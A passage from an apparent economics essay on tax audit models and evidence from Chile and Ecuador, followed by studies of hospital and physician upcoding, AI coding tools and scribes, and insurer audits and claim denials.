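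Honest filers also make reports harder to interpret. In the model with a range of incomes, there is an equilibrium in which everyone underreports, but people with higher incomes underreport by less, so reports still rank taxpayers correctly. Somebody who knew the pattern could work out each person's income. If some filers are honest, a report of $40,000 might come from an honest person who earned $40,000 or from a cheat who earned more. Erard and Feinstein (1994), in *Honesty and Evasion in the Tax Compliance Game*, find that including honest taxpayers changes the model significantly and brings its predictions much closer to the evidence.

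The model also assumes that the authority can't commit to an audit policy in advance. If it could, it might do better. If it credibly promised to audit slightly more than 25 percent of low reports at the starting point, nobody would cheat, and about 180 audits would be enough. Counting only the extra tax on high incomes, the authority would collect $28,000 and spend about $7,200 on audits, leaving $20,800. Without the promise, it is left with $20,000, and its records contain 60 false reports. Against the tools that cut d to 0.5, a promise to audit just over half of low reports would prevent cheating equally well but require twice as many audits.

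But the authority would know that these audits would all find nothing. Once the returns were in, it would be tempted to skip the audits to save money, and taxpayers would expect that. A legal requirement to carry them out, or a budget reserved for them, might make the promise believable.

Much of the research on audit policy assumes such promises are possible. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compare random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the authority audits only people who report income below a set level. They find the cutoff rule is never worse than random audits. If taxes and fines are lump sums, it is also the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

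Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, study a ruler who wants to extract money from subjects of unknown wealth. In the efficient schemes, richer subjects pay more up front and are less likely to be audited, and the ruler pays rebates after audits. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, identify a smaller set of schemes that still contains the best ones. Rebates look more attractive when better tools for filers and auditors double the number of honest people who face an audit.

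### Reports from the other side of the deal

An auditor's job is easier if someone else has already reported the same number. In a study of Danish income tax published in 2011, Kleven and colleagues compared income that only taxpayers themselves reported with income that third parties, such as employers, also reported. Pomeranz (2015) writes in *No Taxation without Information* that they found generally low evasion except on the small fraction of income for which the government had no third-party report. In the model, such a report raises d to nearly 1 and lowers c to the cost of comparing two numbers.

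Value-added tax goes further by giving the third party a reason to report. In Chile, a firm pays 19 percent of the difference between its sales and its input costs. The seller would like to understate a sale, but the buyer wants a receipt for the full price, because the receipt reduces the buyer's own tax. The transaction then appears in two firms' books, written by parties with opposite interests. This breaks down at the last sale, because an ordinary shopper has no use for a receipt. (A patient is in much the same position when a doctor's office chooses the level of a visit.)

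Pomeranz tested whether this paper trail deters evasion in two randomized experiments with the Chilean tax authority. In the larger one, covering 445,734 firms, the authority sent more than 100,000 randomly chosen firms letters suggesting that they faced a higher risk of an audit. Those firms' payments rose immediately and strongly, but the effect was much weaker on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers, even within a single firm. A paper trail makes evasion easier to detect, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the threat of an audit should have had more effect where the trail existed. The weaker response suggests that firms were already evading less on sales to other firms.

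The other experiment involved 5,600 mostly rural, very small firms whose input costs looked suspiciously high compared with their sales. Half of them, chosen at random, received notice of an upcoming audit. Because of delays and a large earthquake, the tax authority audited only 1,527 of the 5,600, but those audits identified 2,829 trading partners. The notified firms' suppliers paid more tax, but the notified firms' customers did not. This fits the incentives, since a buyer who expects an audit wants receipts to support its costs, and those receipts reveal the supplier's sales.

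Pomeranz considers the popular term "self-enforcement" misleading because the paper trail deterred evasion only if firms thought somebody might check it. Most firms kept their records in handwritten books that the tax authority saw only during an audit. Software that could read and match millions of such entries would make the threat of a check far more credible, but it would not detect sales that neither party had recorded.

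### Lines that nobody else reports

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' reported revenue with third-party data, such as customers' purchase records and credit card sales. It sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms that had reported less than the total implied by these sources to file amended returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, analyzed how the firms responded. Because the notices concerned past years, any changes in the amended returns reflected changes in reporting rather than in business activity.

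Only 10 to 20 percent of the firms filed an amended return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms didn't respond, and legal constraints made it hard to prosecute them. The model's d should therefore be the probability that an audit ends in payment, which takes more than finding a discrepancy. AI that finds more discrepancies won't deter much evasion if firms can ignore the notices.

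Firms that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A sample notice lists revenue of $190,500 on the return and $255,300 in the authority's data, a gap of $64,800. A firm that closed the gap and followed this pattern would also add $62,208 in costs. After giving employees the required 15 percent of profits, it would owe about $550 more in tax at the 25 percent rate. Without the added costs, it would owe $13,770 more.

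Some of these costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues explain that the authority used profit as a share of revenue to choose which firms to audit, so a firm could avoid suspicion by omitting both revenue and genuine costs. But they doubt that firms were just correcting honest mistakes. More than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000, and 28 percent of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all. Firms most often added costs to a line called "Other Administrative Costs," which is hard to verify. Reported revenue became more accurate, but reported profit, which determines the tax, hardly changed.

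The notices also revealed what the authority knew. The first round mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size. Firms that amended their returns in response added only 36 cents of revenue per dollar of discrepancy. When later notices stated the amount, firms that amended added 93 cents per dollar, and 36 percent of them matched the authority's figure exactly. Stating the figure increased reported revenue, but it also showed firms how much they had to admit. An authority with better data has to decide whether to state the figure every time it explains why it is questioning a return.

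### Choosing and predicting audits

In the example so far, the authority has had no way to tell one low report from another, but AI could help it choose which to audit. Suppose half of the 720 low earners are wage earners and half are self-employed, and all 200 potential cheats are self-employed. An authority that can distinguish the two groups will audit only the self-employed. The false share of their low reports still settles at 10 percent, but that now means 40 false reports instead of 80. The authority needs 100 audits instead of 200, and 30 false reports remain in the record instead of 60.

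This works only if the selection relies on something taxpayers can't easily change. Ecuador's firms watched their profit rates because they knew the tax authority did. With AI, a filer could test many versions of a return against a model of the audit rule and submit the one that seemed least likely to be audited.

Predictable selection would also undermine deterrence. The equilibrium depends on high earners not knowing whether they will be audited. Suppose they could predict this perfectly, and the authority still audited a quarter of low reports. The 50 potential cheats in line for an audit would report honestly, the other 150 would cheat, and the audits would find nothing. False reports in the settled record would rise from 60 at the starting point to 150. An authority can protect itself by choosing some returns at random, even if its software rates other returns as more suspicious.

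### When the law is unclear

The compliance game assumes that there is a true income for an audit to find. In many large disputes, however, the parties agree on what happened and argue about how the law treats it. For example, when one branch of a multinational company sells to another, the company sets the price and can choose one that moves profits to a country with lower taxes. Governments restrict this with transfer pricing rules, but which prices are acceptable is often debatable. A filer with a good argument may keep the money without hiding anything, so there is no obvious value for d.

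Chile introduced standard rules of this kind. Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning*, using tax and customs records. The paper's 2023 version used difference-in-differences, which compares how affected and unaffected firms change over time. The reform did not reduce multinationals' transfers to lower-tax countries or significantly raise their tax payments. But interviews with tax advisers and data on employment histories showed a drastic increase in consulting services.

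The companies were spending more on advice, and the government was collecting hardly any more tax. AI might make that advice much cheaper, which would reduce the waste. It would also let smaller firms use sophisticated planning, which has so far cost them more than it would save in tax.

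## Do better documentation tools make medical records less accurate?

Hospitals changed how they write and code their records several times before AI arrived, and economists have studied the effect on the codes. Hospitals used codes for severe conditions more often when those codes began to pay more, while the treatment they gave hardly changed. But they also left out many true diagnoses that would have earned them money.

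Since 2022, US hospitals have coded a growing share of patients as complex, and insurers partly blame AI. Some of the new codes are almost certainly wrong. At one hospital system, more than four-fifths of the cases an insurer audited failed to meet the clinical criteria. It is much less clear how many of the other new codes correctly record conditions that hospitals used to miss, because the main studies rely on insurance claims and don't check what the patients had.

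### When a severe code pays more

Medicare's payment categories for pneumonia and respiratory infections are often hard to tell apart, but hospitals received about $2,000 more per patient for the second. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) tracked how often hospitals chose the most expensive code for these patients. Between 1989 and 1996, that code's share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit. Changes in patients' illnesses are unlikely to have differed this much by hospital ownership.

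After 1996 the share dropped significantly, which Silverman and Skinner attribute to bad publicity and lawsuits. The drop suggests that many of the expensive codes had been hard to defend. It doesn't prove that all of them were false, since a frightened hospital may also stop using correct codes.

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) has a cleaner test. Until 1988, many diagnoses had two codes. Hospitals used the higher-paying one for patients who were at least 70 or had a complication, and the lower-paying one for everyone else. Medicare then dropped the age rule, because patients without complications cost about the same at any age, and recalculated its prices. The top codes then paid 11 percent more on average and the bottom codes 6 percent less, according to NBER's summary of the study, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). Hospitals'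 costs hadn't caused this change, so any shift in coding was probably a response to the prices.

Dafny used a sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals moved patients into the top codes, especially where the gap between the two prices had widened most, and gained an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year. She found little sign that they admitted more of these patients, kept them longer or operated on them more. They spent the extra money on care, but spread it over patients of all kinds.

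Insurers now call this pattern, in which coded severity rises without the increase in treatment it would normally bring, discordance. In Dafny's study, it is good evidence that hospitals respond to money but weaker evidence that the new codes were false, because a higher price also gives hospitals a reason to record real complications they used to leave out.

*Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) reports that the 1988 change let hospitals add five or more percentage points to their operating margins just by upcoding. Hospitals with more room to upcode were also more likely to replace their management with a new for-profit team. Managers who were reluctant to upcode might therefore lose their jobs to others who were more willing.

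### True diagnoses that hospitals left out

After a 2008 reform, hospitals could earn more from Medicare by stating which type of heart failure a patient had. In *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*, Sacarny (2018) calculates that always doing so could have raised hospitals' Medicare revenue by over 2 percent, but they collected only about half of that money. Because many doctors practice at more than one hospital, Sacarny could separate the doctors' habits from the hospitals'. Four-fifths of the variation in how often hospitals recorded the type came from how well they got doctors to supply it.

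This large-scale undercoding made the record incomplete and less informative. Two hospitals with the same patients could report different severity just because one was better at pressing its doctors for documentation.

Electronic medical records should have made such details easier to supply, but they could also have made false details easier to supply. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, tried to find out which effect was larger. They define bill inflation as any coding that a sufficiently thorough audit would reverse. They call the alternative costly coding, where a hospital leaves out a patient's real condition because documenting it takes too much work.

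The study used every Medicare inpatient claim from 2005 to 2009 to compare hospitals before and after a reform in late 2007. Before the reform, many chronic diseases qualified a stay for a higher payment. Afterward, Medicare generally required a new illness or an acute flare-up of an old one. Of the patients treated in 2006, 77.7 percent had a qualifying complication under the old rules, but only 40.3 percent would have had one under the new rules. Hospitals therefore had to record more specific details to get the higher payment, which software can help them do. After the reform, hospitals that already had electronic records increased their use of the top codes by 1.64 percentage points relative to hospitals without them.

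That result fits both explanations, so Gowrisankaran and colleagues also looked at codes that lose hospitals money. In late 2008, Medicare began penalizing hospitals for certain preventable conditions that patients acquire in the hospital, such as a urinary infection from a catheter. Hospitals with electronic records then reported relatively more of these conditions, mainly because they were better at documenting whether a patient already had the condition on arrival. A hospital that used its software only to inflate bills would have had no reason to do this.

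Two other results support the costly coding explanation. Hospitals used top codes more when the extra payment for them rose, but only before the reform. The increase at hospitals with electronic records came entirely from nonsurgical patients, for whom it was 2.21 points. Surgical patients had a relative fall of 2.03 points. Surgeons interact less with the software than other doctors do, so it makes sense that the software captured fewer of their patients' conditions.

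This is fairly strong evidence that a documentation tool can make records more complete. But the study uses billing claims and doesn't check the additional top codes against patients' charts, so some of those codes may have been false. An earlier version, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin's *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?* (2016), covered a narrower set of diagnoses. It found almost the same overall effect, 1.6 points, but no significant change for surgical patients, so the surgical result is less certain. The two versions put the extra cost to Medicare at $689.6 million and $1.04 billion a year, a large sum even if every new code was correct.

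### Rising severity since 2022

The electronic records of the 2000s mostly organized what doctors entered. Newer software can search a patient's notes and laboratory results and propose additional diagnoses. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a vendor that advertises five dollars back for every dollar a hospital spends on its coding software. Hospitals that buy a tool for that return may care less about whether it also finds conditions that carry a penalty.

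Wennberg and colleagues wrote their study for Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies, a large group of US health insurers. They examined hospital stays by commercially insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025. They counted a stay as complex if the hospital had listed a complication that put the stay in a higher payment group. The complex share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others.

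Across insurers with about 62 million members, inpatient spending per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024. Wennberg and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of that rise to coding. They compare actual spending with what it would have been if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained at its earlier level. This removes the effect of higher prices, but it attributes any change in the mix to coding, even if patients really became sicker.

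In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' national federation, estimated that a sharp increase in complex coding had cost its member companies an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) describes the period as two years. About 70 percent of the extra cost came from secondary diagnoses that moved a stay into a higher payment group, such as anemia after major bowel surgery.

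In March, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimated nationwide AI-related costs at roughly $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The September estimate is higher than the March inpatient figure even though it covers only the association's own companies. The two estimates probably use different periods or methods, so they don't show that the problem grew between March and September.

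### Anemia codes and blood transfusions

Heavy blood loss in childbirth can cause anemia, a shortage of red blood cells, and a severe case may require a transfusion. If hospitals were really seeing much more anemia, they should also have given more transfusions. Wennberg and colleagues split hospitals by whether the share of maternity stays with an anemia code had grown by more than 30 percent, and compared the two groups. The hospitals above that threshold are a different group from the fastest-growing tenth. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

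| Hospitals | Anemia codes, spring 2022 | Anemia codes, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 | Codes per transfusion, 2022 | Codes per transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in anemia codes | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 10 |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7 | 7 |

At the fast-growing hospitals, anemia codes tripled while the transfusion rate rose by half, although from a very low base. Wennberg and colleagues nevertheless describe the transfusion rates as flat.

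The fast growers may well have started out undercoding. In 2022 they coded about half as much anemia as the other hospitals and recorded fewer cases for each transfusion. Of the 8.3-point rise that followed, 4.2 points brought them up to the others' level and 4.1 points took them past it. If the other hospitals' codes were about right and the patients were similar, roughly half of the increase corrected undercoding and half was upcoding. Both assumptions are shaky. The other hospitals may still be missing mild cases, or may have been upcoding since before 2022.

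On the same assumptions, the codes were about as misleading in 2025 as in 2022 for anyone comparing the two groups. They made the fast growers' patients look 3.9 points healthier than the other group's in 2022 and 4.1 points sicker in 2025.

Transfusions are only a partial measure of treatment, because most women with anemia never get one. Even the hospitals with stable coding recorded about seven cases per transfusion. Doctors usually treat milder anemia with iron, so software that found more mild cases would add codes without adding transfusions, even if every diagnosis were correct.

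The national requirements for reporting additional diagnoses also allow a hospital to list a condition on a claim that its staff evaluated or monitored but did not treat. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*, a rebuttal from the coding profession, accuses the insurers of misunderstanding those requirements.

One insurer did look at patients' charts, auditing maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity stays coded with anemia rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. The insurer, working with its own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical of 2024, fewer than 5 percent of the system's maternity stays that year had a valid anemia code and almost 19 percent had an invalid one.

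That is hard to explain as repair. But Wennberg and colleagues don't say how many cases the insurer checked, how it chose them or which criteria it used. They also report no audit of an ordinary hospital, where some anemia codes would presumably fail too. And because the system was an extreme case, its failure rate is a poor guide to the fast-growing hospitals as a group.

A code can also be true and still mislead the payer about cost. Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks many of the newly coded diagnoses are legitimate but some of the conditions make no difference to the patient's care. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association notes that a secondary diagnosis may rest on a single laboratory value, which makes it easy for AI to find. As software adds milder cases, the list of diagnoses becomes more complete, but each diagnosis code becomes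 a worse indicator of how much care a patient needed.

### Did AI cause the increase?

Wennberg and colleagues selected hospitals by how fast their codes grew and did not check which of them used AI. They infer AI's role from the timing of the increase, its concentration in certain hospitals and diagnoses, and public announcements by vendors and hospitals. Digital Health Insights rightly notes that the research suggests a connection but is not definitive.

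The rise in complex stays matches the timing of AI adoption only loosely. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, and 2024 and 2025 as a period of heavier use. But the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals had already risen from 46.8 to 54.2 percent complex stays by the last quarter of 2023, more than half of their total increase. Hospitals had also been shifting toward more severe codes for years, and Wennberg and colleagues cite a federal finding of a sustained trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019.

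Adoption of generative AI was also too widespread to explain by itself why coding rose so much faster at some hospitals. A federal survey cited in the same study found that nearly a third of US hospitals used it in 2024. If hospitals in the study adopted it at a similar rate, most of those using it were outside the fastest-growing tenth. Perhaps only some products raise coding, or only some hospitals use them aggressively. New managers, consultants or training for doctors could also cause a sudden jump in one diagnosis, and hospitals produced such jumps in the 1990s without AI.

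Insurers' representatives are a little more careful than their headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI appears to be one of them, according to Bot Mutiny. Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes Chalker's colleague Razia Hashmi, who asked why one of two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge. She said some of the coding could be correct but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely. Another possible explanation is that the diverging hospital may have previously documented its patients' conditions less completely than the other.

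Hospitals reject the whole accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls it unsubstantiated and offers other explanations:

- The population is aging and chronic disease is more common, so hospitals treat sicker patients. The association attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to this. It also reports a rise of about 5 percent over the same period in the case-mix index, a common yardstick for the severity of patients' illnesses.
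- Simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with the harder ones.
- Changes in coding guidelines have led to more specific and more severe diagnoses.
- AI makes coding more precise and consistent. People still check the results, and hospitals audit their own coding and have legal, ethical and contractual duties to get it right.

The association adds that insurers automatically cut payments without reading the notes, and that insurers describe their members as sicker when their own income depends on it.

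The case-mix index is weak evidence here because upcoding would raise it too. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's patients, and those weights depend on the codes. The move of simpler cases to clinics is a much better argument. It could explain a good part of the 4.2-point rise at most hospitals, and the insurers' method would wrongly attribute its cost to coding. It less easily explains why the rise was three times as large at a tenth of hospitals. Neither an aging population nor outpatient care explains why anemia codes after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

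The insurers and the hospitals both have money at stake, and each chose which figures to publish. The insurers picked a diagnosis that grew suspiciously fast and an audit of an extreme outlier. The hospitals relied on a measure of sickness that they help to produce.

### Office visits and AI scribes

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examines doctor's office visits at six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established-patient visits that these systems billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The increases were larger for new patients, and at one system the share rose from 60.5 to 80.0 percent.

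Most of that period came before AI scribes were common, and the study has no comparison group of systems without AI scribes. Visits were also shifting to higher levels elsewhere. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that level 4 visits rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits in physician offices between 2018 and 2023. That increase is nearly as large as the combined rise in levels 4 and 5 at some of the six systems.

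The rules for choosing a billing level also changed in 2021. Before then, the level depended heavily on how thoroughly the doctor documented the patient's history and physical examination. Now it depends on medical decision-making or total time. A doctor who made difficult decisions but wrote short notes could therefore bill at a higher level after the change without treating anyone differently or saying anything false.

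Comparing 2021 with 2024 avoids some of this problem. The high-level share for established patients still rose in every category of diagnosis, but by very different amounts. It went from 33.1 to 35.0 percent for ear diseases and from 46.6 to 62.9 percent for a category that includes check-ups. The scribes could have caused these increases, but doctors may also have taken a few years to get used to the new rules.

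Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation, because it would require some kind of conspiracy among software companies or among doctors in unrelated health systems. It suggests that doctors may have undercoded in the past, partly out of fear of prosecution. That is plausible, but the conspiracy argument isn't convincing. Health systems that face the same prices and buy similar software could all shift toward higher billing codes independently, and a doctor can upcode without meaning to.

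A study at UCSF, the University of California, San Francisco, did have a comparison group. It followed 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025, of whom 698 adopted an AI scribe. The adopters generated 5.8 percent more relative value units, the units of work on which Medicare bases physicians' pay. At Medicare rates, this would bring in about $3,044 more per physician each year. (One vendor's claim, which Wennberg and colleagues cite, is $13,000 per clinician.)

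The adopters also handled 2.8 percent more visits. If those visits were typical, they account for about half the gain, and the rest came from billing roughly 3 percent more units per visit. The doctors may have used the time they saved to provide more services, recorded more of what they had always done, or upcoded. A Jay Holmgren, the lead author, emphasizes that the study does not establish whether doctors provided more services or changed their coding. The adopters were volunteers at a single health system, so they may also have differed from other physicians in ways that affected their billing.

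Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than non-adopters'. UCSF takes this as a sign that the AI-written notes met insurers' standards, which seems fair, but it is little evidence that the notes were accurate. If an AI scribe adds an assessment that never took place, the note will still match the billing code.

### How to tell repair from upcoding

GAO concluded in July 2026 that the accuracy of AI scribes and coding tools may be hard to verify and that their overall effect on spending is uncertain. It cites accuracy of more than 95 percent at a five-hospital system, but that figure comes from the software's developer. GAO notes that errors could lead to underpayment as well as overpayment. It also warns that small practices and poorly funded hospitals may be unable to adopt the tools, in which case differences in software could increasingly look like differences in patients.

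Claims alone can't show whether records have become less accurate, just as they couldn't distinguish Dan's corrected visit from Carla's inflated one. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 births a year records anemia in 40 of them before it buys new software and in 123 afterwards, the same rates as at the fast-growing hospitals in the Blue Health Intelligence study. The table shows three hypothetical versions of what happened.

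| Women who really have anemia | Before: correct codes | Before: false codes | Before: missed cases | After: correct codes | After: false codes | After: missed cases | Total errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 115 | 8 | 5 | 80, then 13 |
| 82 | 35 | 5 | 47 | 78 | 45 | 4 | 52, then 49 |
| 45 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 78 | 0 | 15, then 78 |

When there are 120 real cases, the software removes most of the errors. When there are 45, it makes the record much less accurate. When there are 82, the number of errors hardly changes, but the errors go from being mostly omissions, which cost the hospital money, to mostly false diagnoses, which cost the payer money.

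An audit of only the coded cases would find the 45 false codes in the middle version but miss that the software had also led to correct codes for 43 more women. So auditors need to check a random sample of all patients, including those without the code, from before and after the change.

The best study would introduce the software to clinics or hospital wards in random order, so that keen adopters didn't all get it first. Reviewers paid by neither hospitals nor insurers would then judge the patients' conditions by criteria fixed in advance, without knowing who had used the software. Because the software might have written the note, they would have to work from laboratory results, treatment records and, for office visits, recordings. Anemia would be a good condition to start with, since a routine blood test measures it. Office visits would be harder to study, especially where the scribe's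 recordings no longer exist.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues' work on penalized conditions suggests an easier test. If AI tools make records more complete, diagnoses that add nothing to the payment, or reduce it, should increase along with the profitable ones. If only the profitable ones increase, hospitals are probably using the tools to raise revenue. They could do that by adding false diagnoses or by filling in only those missing diagnoses that raise the payment, so someone would still have to check a sample of patients to tell which.

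Waiting to see whether the rise levels off would be less useful, because a plateau would fit both repair and upcoding. Becker's reports in *UnitedHealthcare CEO* that the insurer's chief executive does not expect AI-driven cost inflation to persist. Costs could level off because hospitals ran out of true diagnoses to add, or because they reached the top of the payment scale or began to worry about audits.

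## What happens to the record when insurers fight back?

A doctor who worries about audits may stop recording false diagnoses, but may also leave out true ones. A payer that challenges a claim may likewise correct an error or create one in the opposite direction. Before AI, Medicare's hospital auditors usually read the patient's record before taking money back, and this seems to have discouraged low-value care and some exaggerated coding. Some insurers now lower the billed level of a visit without asking for the doctor's note. These cuts make the record more accurate only if most of the claims they reduce were too high, and there is little public evidence on whether they were.

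### Auditors who read the chart

The Recovery Audit Program, Medicare's largest audit program, hires private firms to find payments Medicare shouldn't have made. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied the firms' audits of hospital stays. A firm ran an algorithm over the claims to flag suspicious ones. In 95 percent of audits, a nurse, medical coder or similar professional then asked the hospital for its documentation and decided whether Medicare had paid the wrong amount. The firm earned 9 to 12.5 percent of whatever it reclaimed after appeals.

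In 2011, reviewers who manually checked the claims that the algorithm flagged judged that 57 percent were paid correctly, 37 percent were overpaid and 6 percent were underpaid. By their count, about one error in seven had cost the hospital money.

That year Medicare also let the firms challenge whether a patient had needed to be admitted. Each firm covered its own region, and some audited far more than others. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of a regional border with their neighbors on the other side. For example, one Oklahoma hospital had 1.44 percent of its admissions audited, while nearby Kansas hospitals averaged 5.42 percent. The firms might have targeted hospitals that were already changing, so Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

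An extra percentage point of auditing in 2011 reduced Medicare admissions by about 2 percent, and they stayed lower after Medicare scaled the audits back. Every dollar spent on the program saved $24 to $29. About 89 percent of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made. The other 11 percent came from money the auditors took back, which was all that officials had counted. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, mostly at the start. Some bought software that checks whether a patient meets the rules for admission.

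Shi used a 2013 rule to test whether the lost admissions had been necessary. The rule barred auditors from challenging the need for any stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to qualify than those who arrived just before, so their stays were more likely to be audited. Florida hospitals began to admit fewer of the after-midnight patients, up to 25 percent fewer among those of middling severity. The after-midnight patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Return visits are a rough measure of harm, and the data did not include deaths, but the result suggests the hospitals mostly gave up admissions of little value.

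This is strong evidence that audits change what hospitals do, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of codes. These audits mainly tested whether the patient needed to be in the hospital, and a hospital could list every diagnosis correctly for a patient who didn't need to be there.

### Did audits remove false codes or true ones?

Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) examined the codes in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* They studied computerized order-entry systems, which let doctors fill a chart from a template or copy text from an older record. The Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* gives the example of a tuberculosis template that also lists heart disease. Unless the doctor deletes that line, a patient with a healthy heart looks sicker and the hospital collects more. The school notes that it is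 unclear whether fraud or error was to blame.

Hospitals that adopted these systems reported more complex patients, which cost Medicare an estimated $1 billion a year. Recovery audits reduced the increase, especially where auditors had learned to spot templates and copied text.

Medicare introduced the audits in some states years before others, so hospitals with and without audits could be compared. *Health Insurance and the Role of Health IT Systems* (Ganju, 2019) presents an earlier version of the study, with data from Arizona, Florida, Kentucky and Maryland for 2004 to 2013. Without audits, the share of patients coded with a major complication rose by 4.2 percentage points in hospitals that adopted the system. With audits, the share fell by 0.6 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

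Ganju argues that if the software had only improved coding, the higher codes would have persisted under audit. This is reasonable, but it assumes that hospitals keep using codes they could defend. A hospital might drop true codes if defending them took too much work, and the claims would look the same.

Joiner and Lin (2025), in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the auditors' findings. They analyzed 3.5 million audits of inpatient care from 2009 to 2015, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. Hospitals with advanced electronic records had 11.7 percent fewer underpayments than hospitals without them, and did not have more overpayments. Joiner and Lin conclude that the software improved coding and documentation.

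The two studies may be compatible, because the software may have inflated codes only where nobody was checking. By 2010 the audits covered the whole country, so most of Joiner and Lin's data come from hospitals that knew someone might check. Ganju and colleagues also found little or no inflation under those conditions. However, an auditor who compares a code with a note will miss a false statement that a template put there, unless the auditor can recognize the template. Many of the overpayments after 2011 were also for unnecessary admissions, which have little to do with the software's effect on codes.

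### Claims that doctors abandon

Insurers make most of their initial decisions with automated rules, and a doctor who disagrees has to decide whether to pursue the money. *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* (Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) follows this process for about 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015, using the electronic messages in which insurers tell doctors what they will pay and why. The table compares Medicare and commercial insurers with Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. The share recovered is calculated from the two rows above it.

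| | Medicaid | Medicare | Commercial insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with at least one item denied at first | 24.2% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Amount denied at first, average over all visits | $20.03 | $9.18 | $7.88 |
| Amount still denied at the end | $15.02 | $5.63 | $4.82 |
| Share of the denied money recovered | 25% | 39% | 39% |
| Doctors' total loss, including the cost of pursuing payment | 18% of revenue | 4.7% | 2.4% |

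Doctors never resubmitted about two-thirds of the denied Medicaid claims. Dunn and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to pursue a claim when it involved more money and when they were more likely to collect. A payer's mistakes over small sums are therefore the most likely to stay in the settled record.

Insurers denied many claims for reasons unrelated to whether the record was true, such as lapsed insurance or late filing. The denials closest to a dispute about facts were those for insufficient information, such as a missing medical justification. Doctors eventually collected on 29 percent of those items from Medicaid, 54 percent from Medicare and 43 percent from commercial insurers. Some of the rest were probably unjustified claims, and others were justified claims that nobody had time to defend, but the payment data don't show which were which.

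Aggressive denial affects patients' access to care as well as the record. Dunn and colleagues found that in states where billing losses were about 10 percentage points higher, doctors were 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid patients.

### How Cigna cuts a visit by one level

In October 2025 the insurer Cigna introduced a policy called R49 for office visits and consultations billed at levels 4 and 5.

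1. Cigna identifies doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their peers. A spokesperson told Becker's that this meant about 3 percent of the doctors in its network.
2. It screens those doctors' claims for visits where the main diagnosis and other details on the claim do not seem to justify the level, as Cantrell (2025) explains in *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*.
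3. It pays such a claim at one level lower and notes the change on the explanation of payment, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*.
4. The doctor can send in the visit's documentation and ask for reconsideration. If it supports the original level, Cigna corrects the payment. If Cigna upholds the cut, the doctor can appeal.
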